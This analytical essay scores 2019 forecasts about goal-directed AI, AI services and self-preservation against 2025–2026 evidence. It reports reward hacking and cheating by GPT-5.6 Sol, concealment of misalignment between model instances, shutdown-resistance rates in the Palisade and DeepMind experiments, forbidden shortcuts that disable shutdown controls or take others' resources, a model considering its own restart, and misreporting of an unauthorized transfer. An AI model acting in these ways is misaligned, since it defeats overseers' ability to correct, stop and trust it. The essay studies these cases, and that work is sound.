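On the lenient reading, Shah's daily arrangement looks realistic. AI can do tasks that would take a person a working day, and people at Anthropic still direct the research. The strict reading depends on the words "but no longer". Confirming it would require showing that an agent doing a day's work has no aims that extend beyond that day, and a 16-hour time horizon is not evidence about an agent's aims.

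### Cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) could not give a confident time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated so often. METR defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallowed. It detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic agent software. On one task, the model put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

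The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR treats these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

The same runs therefore give a horizon of either about a day and a half of human work or more than six 40-hour weeks. METR did not consider any of the numbers robust. It relied instead on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR said the review did not change its conclusions.

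### Reinforcement learning as the route past human performance

Shah wrote that "if we had to guess today" which approach would lead to AI that exceeds human performance, he would guess reinforcement learning. That guess has held up well. The research group Epoch AI found a clear acceleration in several measures of AI capability, seemingly starting with the reasoning models of 2024, but noted that it might not extend to tasks that are harder to verify. Newsroom America credits reinforcement learning with gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. In November 2026, thezvi reported that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers open since 1859.

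A lenient reader would count this as correct, but a stricter one could object that language models learn a great deal by predicting text before reinforcement learning begins, so the route has had at least two parts. Shah also didn't specify which human performance the AI had to exceed.

He was more doubtful that reinforcement learning would produce long-term planners. To train an AI as a chief executive in the standard way, developers would have to let it run companies many times and score each attempt, which would take far too long. They might train it on parts of the job instead, but Shah thought it unlikely, "even with future research", that it would generalize well enough to do the whole job. He concluded that an AI chief executive would probably require some other method, which might not make it goal-directed.

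METR's November tests give this doubt some support. Staff asked models to design new AI evaluations and considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. But these tests measure judgment, and a model with poor judgment could still have long-term goals.

### How Shah's view had changed by August 2019

In January, one reader suggested that reinforcement learning might produce a learned optimizer with goals beyond its current task. Shah agreed that this could happen but asked for an argument that it was likely. By August he had his own argument, which he explained to AI Impacts using tic-tac-toe. A search through possible programs might first find rules of thumb, such as taking the center square. Eventually it might find a program that works through every possible continuation and never loses. Shah argued that gradient descent, the method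 that adjusts a neural network during training, is so slow and simple that for many tasks its best solution may be a model that does its own searching.

He had also become less worried about generalization. He thought an AI trained on an enormous variety of tasks, "probably" by reinforcement learning, would rarely face anything very unfamiliar. He put the chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) within two decades through roughly current techniques at 30 to 40%. If that happened, he thought there was about a 70% chance that the AGI would be a learned optimizer. Multiplying these gives a 21 to 28% chance of both by August 2039. This forecast has a date and a probability, but nobody has fixed a test for either AGI or a learned optimizer.

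Shah's change of mind moved him closer to the default view of what training produces. But he still saw the neural networks of 2019 as collections of heuristics, and he expected a future learned optimizer to be a "mishmash" that would not separate neatly into an objective and an intelligence. He thought such an optimizer would be less likely to pursue instrumental goals in the obvious way.

### Goals that end with the episode

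Another of the January statements was that "current RL is episodic", so people should expect reinforcement learning agents to pursue goals only within the current episode. An episode is one complete attempt at a task, after which the environment resets. If it has T steps, training favors behavior with a high total

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … + γ^(T−1)r_T

where each r is the reward at one step and γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less. Rewards after step T don't count at all.

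The reader who raised learned optimizers doubted that this would limit a model's goals, because a model that had learned to pursue X for reward might not learn to ignore X in later episodes. Shah replied that training would plausibly select against such a model, since it might spend the whole episode making money for future use and so get no reward.

This works only if pursuing the longer-term goal lowers the model's reward. Suppose finishing a task earns 1 point. A model that ignores the task to gather resources for later scores 0, so training changes it. But a model with the same long-term goal might finish the task because it expects this to keep it in use. It would score 1, the same as a model that cares only about the task, so training on the score alone would not favor either.

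Much of GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating fits Shah's expectation because it was reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend, and the score was for the task the model was doing. Other evidence is less clear. OpenAI told METR about incidents including attempts to instruct another instance of the model to conceal evidence of misalignment. The concealment could have served a task the two instances shared or an aim beyond it. The cooperation between separate runs in the Hugging Face incident is ambiguous in the same way.

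The forecast therefore does reasonably well on a lenient reading but is unresolved on a strict one. A direct test would let a model give up reward in one episode for a benefit in the next. Even then, Shah could fairly point out that he was writing about 2019 methods.

### Agents that take their goals from people

In a reply to another reader, Shah wrote that he was "predicting" that agents which get their goals from a person would be less prone to instrumental goals than humans are. He reasoned that such an agent would be uncertain about what the person wanted. He cited the Off-Switch Game, a simple model of a robot that a person can turn off.

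Suppose the robot thinks an action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10 to the person. Acting immediately has an expected value of 0. If the robot waits, and the person switches it off whenever the action would be harmful, the expected value is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. The robot therefore has a reason to leave the switch alone. If it is certain that the action is worth +10, waiting gains nothing, so it no longer has this reason.

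Shah applied similar reasoning to resources. An agent that had seen its user acquire a resource would do the same, but with an unfamiliar resource it might first check what the user would do. He said this assumed a form of imitation learning that let the agent resolve its uncertainty by watching or asking. With the methods of the time, he wrote, the agent might acquire the new resource, leave it alone, or burn it so that nobody could have it.

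That condition makes the prediction hard to use against him. GPT-5.6 Sol concealed misbehavior even though people gave it its tasks, and on a lenient reading this counts somewhat against Shah. But reinforcement learning for high scores is a different method from the one he described, so on a strict reading the prediction hasn't been tested. The prediction also compares AI with humans, and METR's evaluation did not measure how often people would cheat on the same tasks.

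### The 90% estimate

In August, Shah first estimated an 80 to 90% chance that AI would not cause human extinction by optimizing against people. He worried that 90% was far too confident, but said the chance still felt closer to 90%. Nobody can resolve the estimate yet, because it has no date and assumes no further work by safety researchers.

Even without that assumption, survival since 2019 would be weak evidence. Suppose a pessimist gave extinction a 50% chance, compared with Shah's 10%, and both spread the risk evenly over 50 years. The chance of surviving the first seven years would be 1 − 0.1 × 7/50 = 0.986 for Shah and 1 − 0.5 × 7/50 = 0.93 for the pessimist. The likelihood ratio is only about 1.06 in Shah's favor, and it would be smaller still if most of the risk came later, when AI is more capable.

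Some of the reasoning behind the estimate is easier to check than the estimate itself. Shah was optimistic mainly because he expected AI to develop gradually enough for people to notice and correct problems. He put the chance of doom at about 70% if AI went from below human level to vastly above it within a week. He also said he would be very surprised if AI caused extinction through deception without anyone having first caught it deceiving people in a less harmful case.

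People have now caught such cases, including GPT-5.6 Sol's concealment. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported this behavior, because more dangerous tendencies would probably have come to light too. The harder part of Shah's forecast is that researchers would fix the underlying problem rather than just patch the symptoms and redeploy. He said evidence about how the AI community handles such problems could change his mind. A fall in detected deception could mean researchers had succeeded, but METR warned that it could also mean models had learned to evade detection.

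## Eric Drexler's forecast of AI services instead of a single agent

Shah thought economic pressure would probably lead people to build goal-directed AI. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, expected the same pressure to lead to AI services instead. In January 2019 he argued that these services could provide everything people wanted from a superintelligent agent, so building the agent would add danger and very little value.

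### General ability without a general agent

Drexler uses "service" to mean a task that a system performs for a client, which may be a person or another program. LessWrong's reference entry *AI Services (CAIS)* defines an AI service as one that delivers bounded results with bounded resources in bounded time. Drexler's main example was translation. A superb translation system might need deep knowledge of history, psychology and chemistry, but its task ends when it returns the text. Acquiring money or resisting shutdown would only make it slower and more expensive.

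Drexler attributed general intelligence to the whole collection of AI services, whereas people often picture it as one mind that can learn anything. If a client needs something that no existing service provides, other services can design, train and test a new one, so the collection can take on any task even if no single service can.

Drexler applied the same idea to AI research. He argued that advances in AI will let people gradually automate every human task, including the tasks that make up AI research. This could cause the runaway acceleration known as an intelligence explosion without requiring any system to rewrite itself. One program might search for better network designs while another helps lay out chips, and engineers would then test the resulting model and release it as fixed software. A carmaker already works this way if it pools the driving data from all its cars, trains a better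 driving system centrally, and sends every car the update.

Drexler expected people to want some agents that plan and act in the world, but he doubted that anyone would gain much from a single agent that does everything and modifies itself.

### The forecast and the advice

Drexler devoted a section of his report to separating description from prescription. On the descriptive side, he noted that companies already sold translation and face recognition, and that researchers already used AI to search for network designs. He expected these trends to continue until services covered nearly every task. He also expected high-level services to arrive before general agents, so developers would have little reason to build such agents.

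Drexler made his riskiest statement about specialization, writing that "an efficient text-translation system will never plan a vehicle path", just as a bus will never set a land speed record. He reasoned that unneeded abilities use computing power, so developers who care about cost will leave them out.

Drexler advised developers to deliberately keep building AI as separate services rather than a single agent. He recommended having some systems propose plans and others criticize them, limiting what each system knows and can use, and training models to predict what people would approve of. He thought it fortunate that his advice matched the existing trend, because developers adopt safety measures more readily when the measures don't slow them down.

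Scott Alexander's *Book Review*, published on Slate Star Codex in August 2019, is useful evidence of how people understood the forecast before its outcome was known. Alexander pointed out that Google Translate and AlphaGo were two different AIs, and took Drexler to mean that superintelligent systems would stay separate in the same way, so that nobody could ask the service that runs presidential campaigns to design a rocket. He also suspected that services would be less effective than agents, which would eventually create pressure to build agents. He knew that Drexler disagreed but couldn't see why.

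### Two verdicts from 2023

OpenAI published its first paper on the language model GPT-2 a month after Drexler's report. By 2023, its successor GPT-4 could translate, write code and answer legal questions with a single trained network. Matthew Barnett, a researcher who studies trends in AI, published a critique of the forecast in June that year, and Drexler published a section-by-section update in July.

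Barnett's main complaint was that Drexler had missed foundation models, which are expensive to train on very broad data but cheap to adapt to many tasks. In Barnett's hypothetical example, automating each task from scratch costs $1 trillion, while a general model costs $999 billion plus $1 billion for each task it is adapted to. The first task costs $1 trillion either way, but a hundred tasks cost $100 trillion by the first method and about $1.1 trillion by the second. Automation would therefore spread fast once the general model existed, whereas Barnett had taken Drexler to expect a slow advance from the cheapest tasks to the most expensive. Only a few companies could afford the general model, and a flaw in it might affect products across the economy.

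Barnett admitted that Drexler may never have meant that developers would train a new model for every task. A commenter remembered Drexler saying that he could easily imagine the whole ecosystem of services on one floor of DeepMind's building. The concentration of AI development in a few companies therefore does not clearly count against his forecast.

Drexler thought his abstract model fit reality "quite well", although language models had turned out very different from anything he had anticipated. The two men marked his claims as follows:

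| Drexler's claim in 2019 | Drexler in 2023 | Barnett in 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI can speed up AI research without modifying itself | Right so far | Expected the same |
| There will be many AIs, not one unified entity | Right so far | Right |
| Specialized systems will provide specialized services | Wrong about the systems, right about their roles | Wrong, if Drexler meant separate training for each task |
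| Broad knowledge is compatible with narrow tasks | Right | No verdict |
| Opaque networks can still be transparent in what they do | Right so far | Probably exaggerated |
| General agents are more complex to build than services | Significantly weakened, but not refuted | No verdict |
| General agents offer no compelling value | Less valuable because of services, but people will probably build them | No verdict |
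| Deep learning will remain the main method | No verdict | Right |

Drexler's concessions about general agents matter most for the dispute over agency. In 2019 he expected a general agent to be harder to build than a set of services, because developers would have to combine many different abilities in one system. Language models already combined many of those abilities, so he concluded that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought. He added that a language model could readily act out the worst kind of agent if someone prompted it to, whether or not it had goals of its own.

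The credit Barnett gives Drexler for deep learning counts for much less. In 2019 a LessWrong user guessed that Drexler would give a 15% chance of AI research moving away from deep learning and reinforcement learning within a decade, and that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would give 25%. If no such move happens by 2029, the likelihood ratio in Drexler's favor, based on those guesses, will be 0.85 / 0.75, or about 1.13. A commenter on Barnett's post said that a list of hits and misses is not very informative until it is compared with what other forecasters expected, and Barnett agreed.

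In June 2025 Drexler in effect gave an answer on foundation models in *Orchestrating Intelligence*, a post in his newsletter AI Prospects. He argued that large models will coordinate the work and smaller ones will supply detailed knowledge, so that "generality itself becomes a specialty." The computing needed to train a model grows roughly with the square of its size, because a larger model has more parameters (adjustable numbers) and also needs more data. The computing needed to train one model with 500 billion parameters could therefore train 100 models with 50 billion each, or 10,000 with 5 billion each.

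Drexler acknowledged that this calculation leaves out the cost of finding experts, preparing data and getting the models to work together. It also leaves out duplicated training, since a hundred specialists trained separately would each have to learn grammar, arithmetic and common sense. Starting from a shared general model would avoid this, but the specialists would then be adaptations of a foundation model, which is what Barnett said the 2019 forecast had missed.

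### One product, counted four ways

In 2026, companies sell a few general AI models as many task-focused agents, which often run in teams. Shimabukuro (2026) dates the start of this shift to October 2024, when Anthropic's Claude gained the ability to operate a computer, and cites the research firm Gartner's projection that 40% of business applications will contain task-specific agents by the end of 2026. Whether these facts support Drexler's forecast depends on what a scorer counts as one AI.

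Claude Cowork, an Anthropic product that does office work on a user's computer, is a good test case. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, described using it in *Import AI 441* in January 2026 (Clark, 2026). He wrote that he had been trying for years to get Claude to help him build a search system for his newsletter archive, and that Cowork did it in under an hour. It copied the articles from his website, installed the software it needed, indexed the articles by meaning, and built an interface. That same week, he had several other agents reading thousands of research papers and writing reports, each of which would have taken him about a week.

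If the unit being scored is the trained model, Drexler was wrong. Cowork runs on a general model that can also translate a text or plan a route, so it still has the abilities he expected cost-conscious developers to remove. His word "efficient" offers a defense, since a company that wanted only cheap translation could still train a small model for it. But that defense turns his forecast into a claim about what developers could do, and the leading developers built general models.

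Drexler was right if the unit is a running instance, meaning one copy of the model working on one assignment. Clark's instance had one job and finished it within the hour. It planned several steps by itself, but the 2019 report explicitly counts task-focused agents as services.

Barnett and one of his commenters had already argued in 2023 about what counts as one AI. The commenter said that all copies of GPT-4 have the same memories, nearly the same values, and no factions, so the world had only a handful of AIs in the sense that matters. Barnett replied that a copy's values can change with its prompt, and that nobody had yet seen groups of copies coordinate. His second point is now out of date, because about 1,200 agents coordinated in the Hugging Face incident of July 2026. A scorer who treats coordinating copies as one agent would give Drexler a lower score for that incident, even though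 he was right about Clark's afternoon job.

If the forecast is scored by product, the result is mixed. Cowork is a general assistant, which one would not have expected from Alexander's reading of the forecast, but many other products are specialized. Suppose a company trains one general model and sells one general assistant, and other companies use the same model to build 49 specialized products. Then 98% of the products are specialized, even though the only model is general.

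The last unit is the whole organization, including its people. Clark chose the tasks, the agents carried them out, and he read the results. Drexler recommends much the same division of labor, in which people choose among plans and AI systems do bounded pieces of the work. Anthropic also uses Claude to help develop its successors, and METR found in 2026 that human researchers still direct that work. This supports Drexler's claim that AI can accelerate AI research without any system modifying itself. It gives less support to his related claim that general-purpose agents have no natural role in the process, because they have a large one, although they aren't the self-transforming kind he had in mind.

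An organization can have goals even if none of its software does. Drexler expected that organizations using AI services would pursue resources and their own survival "hotly", as companies do now. A supporter of the default view could therefore treat the whole of Anthropic as a capable system with instrumental goals and count it as a success for that view, but Drexler could also count it as a success for his.

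Clark credited Drexler with realizing, before ChatGPT, that people would first encounter powerful AI as a collection of services, not as an inscrutable independent agent. Yet in the same newsletter, Clark planned to build "lieutenant" agents that would hand out work while he slept, and imagined agents that would soon work for his ends "and theirs". If Clark is right, the way they are organized could stop fitting Drexler's description even if the models and products stay the same.

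The trained model is the fairest unit for scoring Drexler's statement about translation systems, because he was writing about what developers would build into a system. For the danger of an AI seeking power, the relevant unit is whatever keeps the same goal from one task to the next, which could be a single instance or a thousand instances working together.

### What the forecast excludes

In his 2023 update, Drexler wrote that the services model anticipates a world in which dangerous superintelligent agents could emerge fairly easily, "and perhaps unavoidably". One objection is that this rules out very little, since the model would fit a world full of harmless services whether or not a dangerous agent appeared among them.

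Drexler answered that he had meant to add a framework for thinking about AI, and that he took the importance of agent risk for granted. He had already acknowledged that risk in 2019, when he wrote that the unintended emergence of harmful agent behavior "must be a real concern" and that AI services could make dangerous agents easier to build. His answer defends the framework well, but it doesn't make the forecast any easier to test.

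Two parts of the forecast could prove wrong. The first is the claim that general agents offer no compelling value. One commenter on the 2023 update said that an agent that makes money for its owner with hardly any supervision would be enormously valuable to that owner, even if services could do everything the productive economy needs. Another argued that in a war a single agent would react faster than a group of systems that have to coordinate. Drexler had partly anticipated this in 2019. He accepted that armies and traders might give AI control of fast tactical decisions, but thought they would keep control of strategic ones, where speed matters less and people have time to judge the AI's advice.

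The second is about order, since Drexler expected services to become very capable before any general agent did. In March 2019 a LessWrong user asked for the boldest predictions the model made for the next ten years, and someone proposed a test in reply. It used a list of cognitively difficult jobs, such as lawyer, doctor and engineer. A job would count as automatable if a public AI service let an equally skilled person do it as well in under a quarter of the time, or let someone with little training do it in about the time a specialist needs. The prediction was that over 75% of the jobs would pass before 75% of the time between then and the first single superhuman AGI had gone by. If that AGI arrived in 2035, the deadline would have been 2031.

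Nobody can know the test's deadline until AGI arrives, and the person who proposed the test called its thresholds arbitrary. But a general agent that appeared while most lawyers and doctors were working much as before would still refute the forecast.

Drexler has since moved further from forecasting. In AI Prospects' *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, from January 2026, he wrote that his framework had "anticipated this direction" in AI development, but that the work is "not an exercise in prediction". Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *How and why to read Drexler on AI*, described Drexler's recent writing as not quite prediction or prescription, because Drexler wants readers to see what people could build before deciding what to build. That is a reasonable aim, but a framework that makes no predictions can't be credited with having anticipated anything. The 2019 report is eligible for such credit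 because it made predictions, but its prediction about specialized systems was wrong.

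## The 2019 public debate on self-preservation and the later shutdown experiments

Drexler's forecast covers the whole AI industry and will take years to score. In autumn 2019, several well-known researchers argued about whether a machine with an ordinary task would try to stop people from switching it off, which is easier to test. Since 2025, other researchers have tested this on commercial AI models. The two sides accept most of the numbers but disagree about what they mean.

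The debate began on 26 September 2019, when Scientific American published Zador and LeCun's *Don't Fear the Terminator*. They argued that animals have a survival instinct because natural selection favored it, whereas AI systems did not evolve that way, so their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set. They noted that orangutans are among the most intelligent animals, yet the females do not seek dominance. In the Facebook discussion that followed, Russell proposed that a drive to survive could also come from a source other than evolution.

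### The coffee robot as a decision problem

In *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, Russell gave his coffee-fetching robot a button that disables the person who might switch it off. Suppose the coffee, its only source of reward, is worth 1 and the chance of being switched off is 0.01. The robot's options are then worth:

Ignore the button: 0.99 × 1 = 0.99

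Press the button, then fetch the coffee: 1

The robot does better by pressing whenever the chance of shutdown is above zero and pressing carries no penalty. The reward contains no term for survival, so the robot has only an instrumental reason to stay on.

LeCun and Zador both wanted to change the problem. LeCun said designers would include safeguards in the objective. With a penalty of 10 for disabling a person, pressing the button is worth 1 − 10 = −9, so the robot doesn't press it. Zador pointed out that people might retaliate. If they would stop the robot with probability r, pressing is worth 1 − r, so the robot should press only if r is below 0.01. Russell replied that this was like denying that 2 + 2 = 4 because the answer would change if one of the 2s were a 3.

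LeCun also said that the robot's interest in self-preservation would disappear once it had delivered the coffee. The same is true in Russell's own model, because no reward remains after the delivery. LeCun's other replies were mostly about defense. He said that people could add new terms to the objective when problems appeared, and that a specialized machine built to stop a rogue one would win if it had similar computing power. He compared the worry to a warning about cars without brakes.

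LeCun also mentioned that Facebook had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier. Russell took this as proof that clever people do put the wrong objective into a powerful system, while LeCun saw it as an ordinary example of people noticing a bad side effect and correcting it.

### What each side would have accepted as a test

Nobody in the discussion named an observation that would change their mind. Russell called his point a simple mathematical observation, which no experiment could refute. LeCun said that essentially no AI system of the time was autonomous, and that without some path toward designing one, the participants were "arguing about the sex of angels".

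AI agents now devise their own strategies for tasks, so LeCun's claims have become testable. If he was right that simple safeguards are enough, agents should comply with a clear instruction to accept shutdown. He also thought that instrumental goals were much weaker drives than built-in objectives, which suggests that an agent should accept shutdown when staying on conflicts with those objectives. However, prompts are only a rough stand-in for the objectives he had in mind.

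Bengio suspected that part of the disagreement was about acceptable risk. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem of misaligned values, and that Russell would not be. If so, the three could agree on every probability and still disagree about what to do. Turner later complained that the debaters should have been discussing how probable power-seeking is. Measured rates of shutdown resistance are at least relevant to that question.

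### Palisade Research's rates

Palisade Research, an AI safety organization, ran the best-known shutdown experiment. The philosopher Thorstad (2026) describes its design in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of math problems. Partway through, a message warned the model that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. The researchers counted a run as resistance if the model got around the shutdown and kept answering problems.

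OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88 to 95% of runs when they had no instruction about how to respond. When the user told them to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but Grok 4 resisted much more often. The table combines Thorstad's figures for Grok 4 with two from News Ghana's *Advanced AI Systems Display Self Preservation Tendencies*.

| Instruction to Grok 4 | Runs with resistance |
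| --- | --- |
| Nothing about shutdown | 92.6% |
| Allow the shutdown | 72% |
| Allow it even if this interferes with the task | 67% |
| Allow it, with priority over literally any other instruction | 2% |
| Allow the shutdown, placed in the system prompt | 97% |

The last row is odd because moving the instruction to the system prompt should have reduced resistance. A system prompt contains the developer's standing instructions, which normally carry more authority than the user's.

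Palisade also found more resistance to shutdown when it told models they would never run again, according to TRT World's *Advanced AI models show "survival-like" behaviours, researchers warn*. This could reflect a survival motive, or models might resist less when they expect to restart because they also expect to finish their task later. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, interpreted the results much as Russell would have, with survival serving whatever goal the model was pursuing.

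### Google DeepMind's re-examination

Shah suggested that colleagues at Google DeepMind investigate. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda published the results in July 2025 as *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*. They built a similar environment and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times under each set of instructions. They counted a run as compliant only if the model immediately made the request that would shut it down, so even looking around first counted as a failure.

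Gemini complied with shutdown in 7% of runs when it had no advance instruction about it, and in 84% when the user had told it to comply. Compliance rose to 100% when the researchers told the model that accepting shutdown took precedence over everything else and explained how to proceed. It stayed at 100% when they added that they would wipe the model and replace it with a newer one. The same wording eliminated resistance in o3 and o4-mini.

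In another test, the researchers kept the original wording but asked for the shutdown only after the model had submitted its answers. All three models complied every time. LeCun had said the robot would accept being shut down once it had delivered the coffee, but Russell's model predicts this too, so the result doesn't help decide between them.

Seeing no resistance in 1,000 runs counts heavily against a constant drive to survive. If such a drive had caused resistance in even 1% of runs, the chance of this result would be 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. The calculation assumes that the model took the threat seriously, which is doubtful. In a third of the runs where Gemini had no advance instruction to comply and failed to do so, its written reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. Among failures despite an instruction to comply, the share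 was 89%.

The DeepMind researchers concluded that the models were trying to finish the math and did not know which instruction mattered more. They saw a risk of accidents from unclear instructions but little evidence that a model was pursuing its own agenda.

In December 2025, a participant in a one-week research sprint run by BlueDot repeated part of the work with o4-mini. The model resisted shutdown in about 15% of 100 runs, compared with 23.4% in Palisade's larger sample. It resisted in none of 100 runs with wording modeled on DeepMind's, but even if the true rate were 1%, 100 runs would show no resistance more than a third of the time.

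### Palisade's reply

One of Palisade's researchers replied that the group had never claimed to find a survival drive. It had always thought that models resisted in order to complete the task, and he and Nanda agreed on that. But when Palisade had told models to give shutdown top priority, not all of them had stopped resisting. Making the math problems harder had also made almost no difference, which is evidence against the idea that models resist because the problems are so easy that the shutdown seems like the real puzzle.

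He also said that researchers can find a prompt that removes almost any particular behavior, so finding one explains little. It matters how hard they had to search for the behavior, and Palisade found this one on about its second attempt.

DeepMind's explanation very closely fits the three models the company tested. But DeepMind did not test Grok 4, whose behavior most needs explaining, and confusion about priorities doesn't account for the jump to 97% when the instruction moved to the system prompt.

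### Two scores for one result

A commenter on Google DeepMind's post gave the clearest statement of what remains in dispute. The commenter thought that resistance to shutdown was exactly what the theory of instrumental convergence predicts, and that a clear instruction can override the reasoning behind that resistance, so compliance doesn't show that the reasoning is absent.

One of the researchers replied by distinguishing narrow from general instrumental convergence. In the narrow kind, a model protects itself because shutdown would interrupt the task it has just received. In the general kind, training has given the model a tendency to preserve itself regardless of its task. He thought the narrow kind explained all the results, and he no longer considered them evidence for the general kind.

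The commenter didn't think the distinction mattered much, because a model could receive a different goal in every session, work out each time that staying on would help, and resist shutdown in all of them without having any lasting goal. The researcher answered that if people can set the goal for each session in plain language, they can set limits the same way. He was much more worried about a model with long-term goals that nobody had given it.

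LeCun gets a mixed score from the same data. One or two sentences stopped o3, GPT-5 and Gemini from resisting shutdown, so the safeguard was about as simple as he had said. But he had also expected designers to build it in without being asked. These were commercial models from companies with safety teams, and without those sentences three of them resisted in around nine runs out of ten.

Someone in the discussion proposed a further test in which the model would be told only that its real goal is to obey the user's intent, with no mention of shutdown. He guessed that it would still resist shutdown. The researcher expected the same, because the model wouldn't know what the user intended in such a strange situation. Since both predicted the same result, the test would not settle their disagreement.

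### Tests with more ordinary work

Later experiments were designed to feel less artificial than the math problems. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models seven office-like computing tasks, such as saving a training run before a cost limit ended it. Each task had an approved procedure and a shortcut that was usually against the rules. Some shortcuts interfered with shutdown or maintenance controls, and others took another team's resources.

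The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro accounted for two thirds of these cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had none. The researchers also changed one condition at a time, with 210 runs for each version:

| Condition | Runs in which models took the shortcut |
| --- | --- |
| Forbidden, approved procedure works | 4 |
| Forbidden, approved procedure blocked | 37 |
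| Permitted and useful | 17 |
| Permitted but useless | 1 |

Raising the stakes made no difference, but changing how useful the shortcut was made a large one. This is better evidence of instrumental reasoning than anything in the math experiment, because permission stayed the same and only usefulness changed. It is still evidence of the narrow kind, since in 78 of the 86 cases the model connected the shortcut to its assigned task in its own comments. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues wrote that their results do not by themselves confirm the instrumental convergence thesis.

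A test that gives the model no task to protect would be more informative about the general kind of self-preservation. *Existential Indifference* (2026) describes one by Migliarini and colleagues, in which a model judges whether to replace an AI system with an upgrade, sometimes as the current system and sometimes as its replacement. If the model exaggerates the drawbacks of switching only when it faces replacement, it is biased toward its own survival.

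A case from everyday use is harder to classify. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *得知将被关停后，OpenAI内部模型曾考虑实现自我重启* (2026), reported on an internal OpenAI model that worked as a research assistant. The model read in a staff chat that a system update would shut down its instance, and considered arranging its own restart. It dropped the idea, left handoff notes and warned a researcher about the interruption. After the researcher supplied a missing access key, it moved itself to the new setup. Marcus Williams, a safety researcher at OpenAI, did not consider this misalignment, but said that models planning for shutdown could make other incidents worse. A conscientious employee and a system that valued its own continuation would both have done much the same. In the Hugging Face incident, however, some agents ended their own runs to help others, which is hard to reconcile with survival as an overriding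 goal.

### Weak and strong instrumental convergence

How much these experiments support instrumental convergence depends on which claim the term refers to. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026), Thorstad separates three claims, from weakest to strongest:

- **Goal Realization:** certain things, such as survival or resources, would improve an agent's chances of achieving a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations.
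- **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** they would be likely to pursue them to a degree that, if successful, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Thorstad points out that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Russell's robot goes straight from Goal Realization (something would help it achieve its goals) to Goal Pursuit (it pursues that thing) because it cares about nothing except coffee.

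Goal Realization was true by design in Palisade's experiment, since a model can't solve problems after it shuts down. The results support a limited form of Goal Pursuit, in which some capable models protect their ability to finish an assigned task when their instructions leave room for it. The evidence doesn't support extending the claim to "a wide range of intelligent agents", because most models rarely took the shortcut in the 2026 tests.

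None of the experiments shows Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. Thorstad notes that Palisade studied a single task in which resistance did no significant harm, and that clearer instructions could remove the behavior. He also says the problem was largely limited to one model out of 13, Grok 4. That is fair for the runs that included an instruction to allow shutdown, but in the runs without it, o3 and GPT-5 resisted about as often as Grok 4.

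Turner's theorem, that most reward functions favor keeping options open, doesn't establish the strong claim either. In the theorem, shutdown is a single state that the agent can never leave, so few reward functions favor it. Thorstad imagines replacing that state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep forever. By the same method, most reward functions would now favor going to Dreamland. If real agents would go there, designers have an easy way to make them safe. If they would see that Dreamland is little different from shutdown, counting states is of little use for predicting how they will behave.

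Thorstad's evidence that trained models have better values than a random reward function is weak. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up cancer research, and it refused. A model's description of its own conduct can be wrong. In one of the 2026 tests, Gemini 3 Flash described an unauthorized transfer as approved by the finance department.

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025 and rated the evidence for self-preservation "weakly plausible". The rating describes the quality and direction of the evidence and is not a probability. They found that no study closely matched real-world use, and warned that responsible studies of the most dangerous behaviors might never be able to do so. An experiment in which a model could disempower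 humanity would be too dangerous to run, so both sides should expect a lack of direct evidence for the strong claim, whether or not it is true.

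## The 2019 paper on learned optimizers and later measures of goal-directedness

The shutdown experiments recorded what models did, and each side could explain the same behavior differently. In June 2019, Hubinger and colleagues had pointed to another kind of evidence, the algorithm a trained model runs internally. Most researchers who have since tried to measure goal-directedness have relied on behavior again, and a system can score high on one of their measures and low on another.

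### What training might produce

Training searches for a neural network that scores well on an objective the programmers chose. The network it finds might be a collection of habits, or it might be a learned optimizer, which also runs a search itself. Nobody chose a learned optimizer's objective, which is whatever led to good scores in training.

Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. The agent would score the same in those mazes whether its goal was to reach a door or to reach something red. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, it might navigate expertly to a red object instead of a door.

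They expected varied tasks to favor learned optimizers, and sketched the reason in a small model. It measures optimization in bits, where each bit halves the number of options left. Suppose a network will face N kinds of situation, each needing its own strategy. Training can supply P bits in total, and spends f(x) of them to produce a network that can do x bits of searching for itself. Training spreads the rest over the N situations, so each one receives:

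(P − f(x)) / N + x

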